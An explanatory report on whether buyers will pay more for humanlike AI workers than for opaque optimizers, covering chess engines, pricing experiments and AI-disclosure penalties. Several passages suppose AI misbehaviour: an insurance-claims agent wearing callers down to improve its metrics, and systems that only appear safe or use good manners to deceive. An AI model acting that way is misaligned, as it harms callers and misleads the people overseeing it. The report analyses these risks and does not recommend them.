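# Will markets pay a premium for humanlike AI workers over alien optimizers?

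## The question, the terms and the argument in six premises

Firms now buy AI systems to do work they used to hire people for, from answering customers' calls to writing software. Some writers on AI expect these firms to pay extra for systems that talk, explain themselves and behave roughly as a person would. They think this will lead developers to build AI that people can understand and trust. Market demand would then help make AI safe. If these writers are wrong, buyers may instead favor whichever systems score best on the measures they happen to track.

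An insurer needs an agent to handle claims calls. One vendor sells an AI that talks and reasons like a good clerk. It asks about the burst pipe, looks up the policy, tells the caller which clause applies, and sometimes makes the kind of mistake a tired clerk would make. A rival vendor sells a cheaper AI that does better on everything the insurer measures, but nobody can follow its reasoning. It might ask a caller what month they bought the carpet and settle the whole claim on the answer. Which one would the insurer buy, and how much more, if anything, would it pay for the humanlike one?

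The cheaper system is an *alien optimizer*, an AI that pursues a measured goal effectively but whose methods or motives people find hard to follow or predict. "Alien" describes how the system looks from outside and does not mean hostile. An alien optimizer might settle claims fairly.

"Humanlike" is more ambiguous, because people use it to mean at least three things. Surface humanlikeness consists of cues such as a name, a voice, small talk or expressed emotion. Behavioural humanlikeness means acting, erring and explaining as people would expect a human worker to. Motivational humanlikeness means having goals and values that resemble a human's. A system can have any one of these without the others, as chess illustrates.

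### Stockfish and Maia

Stockfish is a chess engine that plays far better than any person. *Maia-2* (2024), a paper on modelling human play, calls it the strongest engine there is. This report compares it with Maia, a chess program from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson. They point out that most chess programming tries to answer the question "What move should be played?", whereas they wanted Maia to answer "What move will a human play?"

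In 2020, Stockfish searched through a tree of possible continuations and scored the positions it reached in hundredths of a pawn, using rules that human experts had written. It has since moved to a neural network for the scoring. Maia's researchers used the neural network design of AlphaZero, an engine from the AI company DeepMind that had taught itself chess by playing against itself, but trained it on games between people on the free site Lichess. They also removed the search, so Maia simply picks the move a person would most likely make in a given position. They built nine versions, one for each band of player ratings between 1100 and 1900, on a site where the average rating was 1525. Each version best predicts the moves of players rated near the band it trained on, and the 1100 version makes much the same mistakes as an 1100 player.

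Chess sites had long weakened engines such as Stockfish by limiting how far ahead they search, so that ordinary people stand a chance. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different search limit, predict the moves of human players. The strong versions predicted better for players of almost every skill level, even fairly weak ones. Weakening an optimizer this way therefore makes it easier to beat but no more humanlike. Somebody has to build behavioural humanlikeness on purpose, and presumably somebody has to pay for it.

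If a chess site gave Stockfish a face, a first name and banter, the engine would have surface humanlikeness but play exactly the same moves. Maia has no face or banter, but it has behavioural humanlikeness. Neither engine has much that deserves to be called motivation. If anything, Stockfish comes closer, because its target is to win, which is also what a human opponent wants. Maia's target is to match someone else's move, which no club player is trying to do. Behaviour and motivation can differ in an AI clerk too. A system that talks like someone who wants to do right by the caller may or may not have anything like that wish.

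*Legibility* is how easily a user can follow and predict what a system does and why. Maia is the more legible engine for a club player because it makes the moves that club players make. *Interpretability* is how well people can understand a system's internal workings. In the 2020 comparison, Stockfish was the more interpretable engine. A programmer could read its scoring rules because people had written them, whereas Maia chooses its moves with a deep neural network whose millions of numbers nobody wrote and nobody can simply read.

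This opacity is common to today's AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes interpretability as understanding the inner workings of AI systems, and says that nothing in the training of today's models optimizes them to be legible to humans. Josh Batson, who does interpretability research at Anthropic, distinguished interpretability from explainability in a conversation published by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He described interpretability as a step-by-step account of how a model does what it does, while explainability asks for "an explanation that will make sense to you". The AI clerk may give a caller an excellent reason for refusing a claim even though something else inside the system produced the refusal. A readable explanation makes a system more legible but doesn't guarantee that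 anybody understands it.

*Alignment* means that a system reliably pursues what its users and society intend, even when nobody checks. Which chess engine is aligned depends on the user. A grandmaster preparing for a title match wants the best move and should use Stockfish, while a teacher who needs a sparring partner for a twelve-year-old should use the 1100 version of Maia. Chess leaves out the hard part of the definition, though, because an engine can only move pieces and both players see every move. An AI agent that handles insurance calls can do more. It could close calls quickly by wearing callers down until they hang up, which would improve its metrics but go against both the insurer's intention and the callers' interests.

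Alignment in this sense requires a worker to keep doing honest work when unsupervised. The worker need not share the employer's values, since many human clerks work honestly for the wage without caring much about insurance.

### What counts as a premium

People in this debate mix up three preferences. A *human premium* is the extra amount a buyer pays for work because a human does it, with quality held equal. Someone who pays more for a hand-thrown mug than for an identical factory-made one is paying a human premium. A *humanlike premium* is the extra amount a buyer pays for a humanlike AI over another AI of equal quality. The mug buyer might not pay extra for a mug made by a humanlike robot. A preference for aligned AI is a preference for a system that does what people intend, whether or not it is humanlike. Evidence for one of these preferences supports the others only with further argument.

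Economists express such preferences as *willingness to pay*, the highest price a buyer would accept. The best measurements come from settings where buyers may have to spend real money, because people answering a survey can say they would pay more without having to do it. A *disclosure penalty* is the fall in sales, response or trust when people learn that they are dealing with an AI. A *credence good* is a product whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. Claims handling is similar, because a caller whose claim fails will rarely find out whether a better clerk would have paid it.

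The insurer's choice fits in one line of algebra. Say that either AI gives the buyer some common value v per call. The humanlike clerk adds h, the value the buyer puts on its being humanlike. The optimizer adds g, the value of its better work. The buyer picks the clerk if v + h minus the clerk's price is at least as large as v + g minus the optimizer's price. The v cancels, and what remains is

price of the clerk − price of the optimizer ≤ h − g.

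So h − g is the most extra that the buyer will pay for the humanlike worker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is $4 a call and g is $3. The insurer will then pay up to $1 a call more for the clerk than for the optimizer. If the optimizer improves until g is $6, h − g falls to −$2, and the vendor has to price the clerk $2 a call below the optimizer to make the sale, even though the insurer still values humanlikeness at $4 a call.

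When the two systems do equally good work, g is zero and h is the humanlike premium as defined above. A careful experiment would try to isolate h. A market shows only h − g, so experiments could keep finding a sizable h while firms keep buying the optimizer.

The h in the formula is the insurer's, because the insurer signs the contract. Any enjoyment the caller gets from talking to the clerk counts only so far as it brings the insurer money, say through renewals or fewer complaints. If the clerk's manner gets better work done, because callers tell it more about the pipe, that gain makes g smaller and shouldn't be counted again in h.

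### The six premises

Writers who expect markets to favour humanlike and aligned AI seldom lay the case out in steps. In full it needs these:

1. Buyers value a human worker for more than the output.
2. That value carries over to a humanlike AI, even when buyers know that it is an AI.
3. Employers pay for it when cheaper or better options exist.
4. Buyers also pay to understand how an AI decides.
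5. The humanlikeness and legibility that buyers reward go with alignment.
6. Competition passes the reward on to the developers who build such systems.

There are two ways to reach premise 5. The first is based on humanlikeness and uses premises 1 to 3. The second is based on legibility and needs only premise 4, so the argument could hold even if nobody cares whether an AI seems like a person, provided that buyers still pay to see its reasons. Either way, the argument needs both premises 5 and 6 and fails if either is false.

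Premise 1 is the easiest to believe, but it supports the conclusion least on its own. People may prefer a human nurse or judge because a human can sympathise, take the blame and feel ashamed. If so, premise 2 is doubtful, since a humanlike AI might have a human manner without the qualities buyers were paying for. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, an essay on an AI forum, offers a reason to think that some of the value does carry over. It argues that assistants often benefit from being partly companions, so treating them as persons is "economically valuable". The essay also expects early AI agents to go wrong in decidedly non-human ways that surprise and alarm people, which would make them humanlike on the surface but not in behaviour.

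The first two premises require only that h be above zero, but premise 3, which introduces the optimizer, requires h to be larger than g plus any saving on price. That looks hard to meet for a good deal of work, because h is close to zero when the buyer wants only the output. The Next Web (2020) quoted researchers who thought hardly anybody would object to a translation program working differently from a person, as long as its translations were accurate.

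Premise 4 makes commercial sense because a buyer who cannot see why a system makes its decisions cannot tell where it will fail. Amodei hopes to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage for Anthropic, especially in industries whose customers value explanations, and gives mortgage lending as an example where the law already requires them. But legibility differs from interpretability, since a lender may need only a reason that satisfies the regulator and the applicant, and the vendor can sell that without anyone understanding the model.

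Premise 5 matters most for safety. If it is false, a thriving market in humanlike AI may do nothing for alignment, or may harm it, because good manners can also help an AI deceive people. The link between alien motives and danger is also disputed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues that alien motives need not make an AI unsafe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, hold that the bad behaviour of AI systems so far looks distinctly human.

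Premise 6 concerns whether the premium reaches the model's developer and gives it a reason to make the model trustworthy. An insurer may pay more for a trustworthy AI clerk, but the vendor may keep the extra money instead of passing it on to the developer whose model it rents. Or the developer may receive the money but find that making the model look trustworthy costs less than making it trustworthy.

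### Who has made the argument, and who rejects it

Nearly all the published debate is about the last two premises. Both sides tend to assume that customers want AI that works as promised, but they disagree about whether this is enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, made an early and forceful version of the argument in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. He wrote that the binding constraint on deploying it "could well be your ability to align your AGI", which would make a convincing solution worth a great deal of money. His argument relies only partly on the market. He expected the press, governments and company boards to block a system that many experts feared. Developers would then need alignment to be allowed to sell their systems, even if no customer paid extra for it.

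A commenter named Akash replied that companies will solve the safety problems that block sales, but that other problems, more speculative and possibly worse, don't block sales. Akash warned that a field that works only on the profitable problems may come to believe that "our systems are safe when they merely appear to be safe". Aschenbrenner's own post partly supports this objection. He warned that people would be unable to supervise superhuman systems reliably, for instance when a model produces 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. If the developer's experts cannot check such work, customers probably cannot either, which would make alignment an extreme case of a credence good.

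Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics of the "alien" label above, made the general economic case in early 2024, in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*. He argued that "companies usually cater to what their customers want", and that companies that fail to do so usually lose to those that do. He saw no reason for this to stop at some threshold of capability, so he expected consumer preferences and regulation to shape the values of AI more than the developers' own values would. He assumed that somebody solves the technical problem of alignment first, so his argument covers which values developers will try to give AI, but not whether they can succeed.

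The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, though they are more sceptical about AI's powers. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say firms will be constantly tempted to let AI do whole jobs, but that this makes the work harder to follow and control, and that the risk naturally limits how far firms will go. They want regulation to step in where market forces fall short, as they say arguably happened with social media.

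Amodei, the best-known advocate, has a commercial interest in the argument. He told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that "Businesses value trust and reliability" and spoke of "synergies" between Anthropic's safety research and what corporate customers want (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). But he limited this claim to businesses. He said companies that depend on consumers' attention have an incentive to make addictive products, and one of his examples was the chatbot that plays girlfriend. That example is awkward for premise 5, since few products are more humanlike on the surface. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. In Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), he conceded that safety work makes commercial pressure harder to handle.

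Others think the outcome depends on conditions that people can change. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* contrasts alignment "taxes", the extra costs of building an aligned system, with "windfalls", where the aligned approach is also the profitable one. It argues that public awareness can create windfalls and that regulation can shift the tax onto unaligned approaches.

The most direct denial comes from *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook. It argues that "markets are likely steering us towards the creation of an uncontrollable artificial superintelligence" because of an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Everyone in a town might prefer quiet bakeries, but one loaf more or less makes no difference to the noise, so each customer buys the noisy bakery's cheaper bread and the bakery thrives. A buyer who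 saves money on a slightly riskier AI system is in the same position, except that the risk falls on the whole world. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models competing for customers and votes, starts from the same idea. It says that compared with the incentives to optimize AI for winning, "the incentives to ensure safety are far weaker", because the public bears most of the harm. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, makes the milder claim that the need to sell products "inevitably complicates the mission of understanding how to build aligned AI systems".

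*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers cannot tell which AI systems are trustworthy. It draws on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will not pay a sound car's price, so the owners of sound cars stop selling. Every AI vendor uses the same reassuring language, so buyers discount all of it equally, and careful developers earn nothing for their care. The paper proposes independent certification, on the theory that buyers would reward trustworthy systems if they could recognise them. Formal models of the question have also started to appear, with mixed results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes conditions under which profit-seeking firms invest in safety, whereas in Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, prices restrain misaligned AI agents only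 in part.

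## Do buyers pay more for work done by a human?

People may prefer to deal with a human for different reasons, and how their preference changes as AI improves depends on the reason. Some expect a human to do better work, so their preference should fade as AI gets better and reverse once AI is ahead. Others value a human's involvement for its own sake, as the buyer of the hand-thrown mug does. This is the human premium proper, and it can last however good AI gets, though these buyers may still choose a machine that is good or cheap enough. Still others think it wrong for a machine to hold a certain job, so neither quality nor price should move them much.

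Premise 1 is that buyers value a human worker for more than the output, so a preference for humans based on expected quality doesn't support it. A customer who demands a person because the chatbot keeps failing wants the problem solved and would accept a better chatbot.

### What people say they want

Customers say they want to be able to reach a human. Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% said it was essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a way to reach a human agent. Half said the technology makes dealing with companies easier. These answers are consistent if customers want human agents as a backup they hope not to need. But respondents didn't have to pay for this access, so calling it essential doesn't show that they would pay more for it.

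Bad experiences probably explain a good deal of this. Gartner (2026) reported in a later release that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 7,652 consumers in 18 markets by Twilio, which sells software for customer communications. Australians gave the most hostile answers, with 83% saying they try to get past AI agents to a person. They report giving up an average of 101 seconds to do this, while an AI interaction saves them 63. Yet only 25% of them said that AI agents fully resolve their queries most or all of the time, and a third would prefer the AI if it were faster. Service this poor is a good reason to seek a human, even for customers who don't value human contact in itself.

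*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a university study by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), looked beyond customer service. It asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and how much of each they would hand to an AI agent that could do it completely. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People also trusted human workers more than AI agents, at 3.41 against 3.02 on a five-point scale. They trusted a human working with an AI about as much as a human alone, at 3.43.

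In that survey, respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, often because they wanted to do the tasks themselves. This reluctance has little to do with hiring people, since someone who enjoys planning a holiday won't necessarily pay a travel agent to do it. Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay, as a one-off, for an automated version of each task. The median answer was $10 and 29% of answers were zero, but one was $200,000, which shows how little a hypothetical question constrains the answers. They didn't ask what people would pay a human to do the same task, so a premium for human work can't be calculated from their figures.

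Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults in 2025 to separate worries about AI's performance from moral objections to using it. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how each person rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations twice, first with existing AI and then with an imagined AI that does the job better than a human and for less money. The survey also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a role is wrong whatever the benefits. People supported automating 30% of the occupations with existing AI and 58% with the better, cheaper kind, so the objection went away for about 260 occupations when AI improved and cost less.

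People opposed AI taking a small group of jobs, including those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. The idea of AI doing the work aroused strong moral repugnance for about 12% of occupations, among them funeral directors, athletes and artists, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article that a Shanghai university reposted. Support for AI that only assists a human was about 94% from the start, so it had little room to grow.

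Riley cautions in the same article that the answers are hypothetical and that people may feel less comfortable once automation arrives. The answers could also overstate resistance to automation, since Friis and Riley asked people what they would support, and people may behave differently as buyers. For example, someone who objects to automating funeral directors might still book an automated funeral if it is cheaper.

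The art market offers a small example. Artists are on the list of repugnant cases, and more than 6,000 of them protested when Christie's held a sale of AI-generated art in New York in early 2025. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that the sale still beat its estimates and took in over $700,000. An auction can succeed with only a few keen bidders, and novelty must have helped. But moral objections protect human work only if the objectors would otherwise have bought the substitute, or if they can get it banned.

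For a decade, psychologists have studied a related question, how people react to algorithms, and they have named two opposite tendencies. *Algorithm aversion*, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015, is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms people. *Algorithm appreciation*, which Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019, is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Wheeler and colleagues think differences between tasks explain much of the conflict between these findings. People rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective, and they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unique about them. Morewedge suggested a different reading in the title of a 2022 paper, *Preference for Human, Not Algorithm Aversion*. Premise 1 needs Morewedge's reading, because a dislike of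 faulty algorithms would disappear once the faults were fixed.

### What people pay

Measuring a human premium requires selling comparable human and machine work for real money and controlling what buyers know. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, did this with computer games. Their three studies involved 1,025 people in the United States and produced more than 1,600 games.

In the first study, 296 participants each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, with falling blocks or a paddle and ball, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game after each one. They could try each version before writing the next message. Then they became customers for one another's games. The second study recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, only as designers, and the third recruited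 549 new participants only as buyers.

The AI competitor was at a disadvantage. A language model received one standard request to make the basic game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play", and its single reply went to the same coding agent that the humans used. The model could not play the resulting game or revise it.

Customers tried a new game and the plain game it was based on, then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new one for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A computer then drew a random price. If it was below the customer's maximum, the customer paid the random price and got the new game. Otherwise they paid nothing and played the plain one. Under this rule, which economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, customers do best by naming their true maximum, because they could miss a game they would gladly have paid for if they went too low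 and could overpay if they went too high.

In the first study, people offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The professionals' games got better ratings than the amateurs' but still fetched less than the AI's. Customers in the third study also found the AI's games more creative.

The test of a human premium came from what customers knew. Some learned who had designed each game and others didn't. With the designer hidden, the AI's lead could reflect only how good the games were. With the designer revealed, any human premium would shrink that lead:

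human premium = AI's lead when hidden − AI's lead when revealed.

Across the studies, AI work led human work by 6.8 cents when buyers weren't told who did it and by 6.0 cents when they were, so the estimated premium for human work is 0.8 cents. If the true premium were zero, chance would produce a difference at least that large 79% of the time.

The estimate is too imprecise to show that people don't care whether a human did the work. A p-value of 0.79 on a difference of 0.8 cents implies a standard error of about 3 cents, so a true premium of 6 or 7 cents would still fit the data. That is not trivial for a game worth 37 cents, but it would only roughly cancel the AI's lead, and the AI was working from a single prompt.

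Conlon and Schwardmann also tested other explanations for this result. Customers couldn't tell who had made a game without a label. When asked, they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human work and the human games 58%. They had noticed the labels, which they later remembered correctly for 93% of games. In the third study, telling some customers that the human designer would receive whatever they offered made no difference.

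The designers had expected their own games to fetch more than the AI's, by 9 cents according to the amateurs and 17 cents according to the professionals. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. If buyers' expectations are equally out of date, some of the current demand for human work comes from a mistaken belief that a short demonstration could correct.

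Fiction gives a similar result, with a sharper contrast between what readers say and what they pay. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments in which readers consistently marked writing down when they thought a machine wrote it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked whether readers also pay less. They gave 654 Americans the opening of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers learned that an AI was the author, and the rest believed it was Brown.

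Halfway through the story, the researchers stopped readers and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus, or how many minutes of transcribing text, they would give to finish it. They used the same random-price rule as in the game market. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered about 18 cents on average for the ending, within 0.2 cents of what other readers offered, and were willing to work just as long.

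Afterwards, 36.6% of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, the AI label lowered the story's ratings by half a standard deviation, a large drop, but had no significant effect on what they paid. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, quotes the two researchers: "Many seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are." They concede that these readers were already halfway through the story. Readers who want to know how a story ends are more willing to overlook the label, so it might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop.

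With visual art, by contrast, people valued work less when they believed that AI had a part in it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites this result from auctions by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas in which bidders had a financial reason to bid honestly. Even slight AI involvement lowered an artwork's value disproportionately, as if the machine had contaminated it.

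If buyers in general think like this, the game market was a poor place to look for a human premium. An AI had coded every game in it, and the human designers were labeled as having worked with an AI, so a purist would have objected to both kinds of game. That can't be the whole explanation, because Abel and Johnson compared an AI with a human author working alone and still found no difference in payment. More likely the premium depends on the good. A painting's price depends on who painted it, but few people know who designed the games on their phones.

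Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, analysed 241,517 parcels from 32 Chinese university campuses, where customers of Alibaba's logistics network could book either a human courier or a robot vehicle. Robots carried 57% of the parcels. When one station cut the human courier's fee from 2 yuan to 1, a saving of about 14 US cents, the robots' share fell by 27 percentage points. Robots and couriers also differ in speed and reliability, so the choices reflect those differences as well as any taste for human contact.

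Customers wanted less human contact for some parcels. They were 11 percentage points more likely to choose the robot for condoms, sex toys or lingerie, which a human courier might react to. Human involvement can therefore have negative value, which premise 1 leaves out. Results from other commercial settings are just as mixed. Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that disclosing a chatbot at the start of a sales call cut purchases by 79.7%, but when Jabarian and Henkel let job applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, most chose the AI.

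### Care and advice

A one-minute game is easy to sample, a bad one harms nobody, and the player never deals with the designer. People who pay for therapy or legal advice are buying, among other things, another person's attention, judgment they can't check, and someone who answers for mistakes. The game market had none of these, so its result applies best to goods that buyers can try out and whose makers they will never meet. Conlon and Schwardmann expect it to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about music and books, where stars dominate, or about scientific research, and they acknowledge that buyers might pay more for human work if they got to know the maker.

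Emotional support is closer to the kind of work premise 1 is about. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,951 people for three studies and asked each to recall a recent emotional experience. Participants then chose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study. On average they expected more emotional support from the human, but also more judgment. The customers who had robots fetch their condoms presumably also expected more judgment from a human.

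In two of the studies, the researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people didn't get the one they had chosen. Everyone knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The chats lasted five minutes, and both kinds of partner had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human did. Those who had chosen a human but got the AI mostly rated it no better than a human, apart from a small difference in satisfaction. Another language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whichever partner the person had wanted.

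This supports premise 1 up to a point. The AI's usual advantage in such tests largely disappeared among people who wanted a human, even though its messages to them were as kind as its messages to everyone else. But the preference faded quickly. After the five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human, and the shift also occurred among people who had originally asked for a human.

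A longer study with OpenAI found a smaller shift in the same direction. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would turn to an AI about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would turn to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). Answers hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal topics, so what people discussed seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the software.

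Therapy was among the jobs that Friis and Riley's respondents ruled out for AI, however well it performed, yet most of Shi and colleagues' participants took their troubles to a chatbot when they had the option. The two results are compatible because the human in Shi's study was an untrained stranger from an online panel, and participants who asked for a human and got one received less support than they had expected. A friend or a good therapist would be a much stronger alternative to the chatbot. Participants also didn't pay for the conversations, and the researchers asked whom they would choose next time but didn't track whom they later turned to. Still, if a few minutes with an AI can change so many answers, a survey of people who have never tried it is a poor guide to what they will want in ten years.

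### Human work as a luxury

The human premium might also grow because AI becomes so good and cheap. McGurk and Khachaturov, both at Cambridge, argue that AI will flood markets with adequate text, images and plans, making work with a verified human behind it scarce enough to carry status. They compare such work to a Veblen good, which people want more of as its price rises because the price shows off the owner's wealth or taste. A hand-stitched suit sells partly for this reason. McGurk and Khachaturov expect most of the value in such an economy to go to the owners of AI infrastructure and a smaller share to a few prized human workers, while the middle of the professions loses out.

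Buyers of human work may be paying for several different things. In therapy or teaching, they may be paying for the presence of a person who has chosen to attend to them. With a handmade pot, they may be paying for its origin and the trace of someone's effort. With a lawyer or physician, they may be paying for someone to bear responsibility if the judgment is wrong. Most experiments so far concern origin and effort, as in the case of the pot.

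A market in verified human work would need labels that people can believe, since a finished essay rarely reveals who wrote it. McGurk and Khachaturov set out the condition for an honest label as

c_A > π > c_H.

Here π is the premium that the label earns, c_H is what it costs a human to prove that the work is theirs, and c_A is what a seller of AI work expects faking the claim to cost, including lawsuits and lost reputation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the label adds $20 to the price of an illustration. If proof costs an illustrator $5 and faking costs $50, human illustrators use the label and cheats don't. If better imitation makes cheats harder to catch and their expected cost falls to $10, they use it too. Buyers then can't rely on the label to identify human work, so they stop paying extra for it. As AI spreads, human work becomes rarer, which raises π, and imitation improves,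 which lowers c_A, so faking becomes more profitable.

The argument is a forecast, and the paper acknowledges that little evidence supports it so far. In a table grading the evidence for its own claims, it rates the claim that labels of human origin raise willingness to pay as "supported in bounded domains". It finds no direct systematic evidence that human labour is becoming a Veblen good. Its market example is Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work, but it says that Cara doesn't yet show a lasting price premium. It also cites a precedent that counts against the forecast. Most craftsmen of the industrial revolution didn't move into selling luxury goods, and factories undercut them and eventually displaced much of their trade. Even if a premium does emerge, it may support few livelihoods, because the customers who can afford it are largely those who have profited from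 automation.

The failure of labels in the game and story experiments is weaker evidence against this forecast than it seems. Those buyers were alone at a computer spending cents, and nobody would know what they had chosen. A purchase can only bring status if other people know about it, and Abel and Johnson suggest that people might pay more for human writing in public to signal their values. An experiment that let buyers show their purchases to people they know would be a fairer test.

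Responsibility is a stronger reason to pay for humans than status, because the law often requires a human to be responsible. Where only a licensed professional may sign off on a diagnosis or a building plan, clients pay for a human whether or not they prefer one. Outside these professions, people may want someone to answer for mistakes without caring who. In Twilio's survey, 60% of Australians said the brand should be responsible when an AI's error costs them money or significant time. A company can satisfy them by paying compensation, even if no human was involved in the original work.

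## What happens when customers learn that the worker is an AI

People on the phone often can't tell a human from an AI, so researchers can change what customers believe about a worker without changing the worker. In a disclosure experiment, the same AI system gives the same pitch to two randomly chosen groups, and only one group learns that it is an AI. Any difference in sales must come from how customers respond to learning this. The experiment tests premise 2, that a humanlike AI keeps some of a human worker's value even when buyers know it is an AI.

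The disclosure penalty is easy to confuse with the human premium. A customer who hangs up on a bot may want to deal with a person, or may just expect the bot to be useless, and we can't tell which from a simple comparison of sales.

### The 2019 sales calls

The best-known disclosure experiment predates modern chatbots. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive calls offering loan renewals from either human workers or tightly scripted chatbots.

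The experiment had six conditions. In two of them a human called, either a proficient worker or an inexperienced one. In the other four a chatbot called. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a release from the journal's publisher, the company told some customers that the caller was a bot at the start, some after the conversation, some only after they had bought something, and some never.

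When the company didn't tell customers that they were dealing with a bot, the bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it told them at the start, purchases fell by 79.7%. For every 100 sales by an undisclosed bot, a disclosed bot made about 20 and an inexperienced worker about 25.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, and some ended the call early. They also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same bot. Luo and colleagues conclude that these reactions came from how people see machines, not from any lack of competence in the bot.

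The complaint about knowledge was a factual mistake, so experience should correct it. Customers who had used AI before reacted less badly. The complaint about empathy may be harder to remove, because a customer can admit that a bot sounds kind and still believe that it doesn't care.

Telling customers later that the seller was a bot also reduced the penalty. Customers who found out after the conversation had already heard a competent pitch, but they could still refuse to buy from a machine. If they had mainly wanted a human seller, the delay shouldn't have helped much. It seems more likely that many of those who were told at the start stopped listening. The delay may also have helped because people who have spent several minutes discussing a loan may not want to back out.

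### What the penalty costs a firm

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 calls by an unannounced bot earn a firm $500, or $5 a call. If disclosure cut those earnings by 79.7%, the firm would lose $398.50, or about $4 a call. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a smaller penalty, with about 11% fewer truck drivers responding when a Chinese freight platform's voice bot told them it was a bot. If the firm's earnings fell by that much, it would lose $55, or $0.55 a call.

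The firm can compare this loss with what it saves on wages. If its human staff sell as well as the unannounced bot, replacing them with an announced bot pays when

s > d × r.

Here s is the saving per call, r is what a call earns and d is the disclosure penalty as a share of earnings. Suppose a call earns $5 and the bot saves $3. With Luo's penalty, the firm would lose $4 to save $3, so it should keep its staff. With the truck drivers' penalty, it would lose $0.55 to save $3, and the staff would lose their jobs. The two options break even at a penalty of 60%.

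This firm would therefore pay at most d × r more for a human than for an equally skilled bot that customers are told is a bot. The firm gains the same amount if it uses the bot and doesn't tell them.

### Has the penalty shrunk?

The penalty is probably smaller now. Luo's bots followed a script, whereas language models can answer almost any question a customer asks. Far more customers have also used AI now, and such experience already reduced the penalty in 2019. But few newer trials make the comparison needed to confirm this.

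The largest trials of language models in selling don't test how customers react to learning that the worker is an AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven field experiments at a large cross-border retail platform. One of them, in September and October 2023, included 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds of them got a chatbot that could answer in any language, and they spent 16.3% more on average than the rest.

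The experiment shows that customers prefer an AI's answer to no answer, because customers without the AI got only an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The platform had too few human agents to answer questions before a sale, so it kept them for problems afterwards. The experiment had no human sellers and no hidden bot, so it can't measure a disclosure penalty, which would depend on how much customers mind learning that the seller is an AI. Fang and colleagues detected no difference in sales when the platform compared AI-written advertising with human-written advertising.

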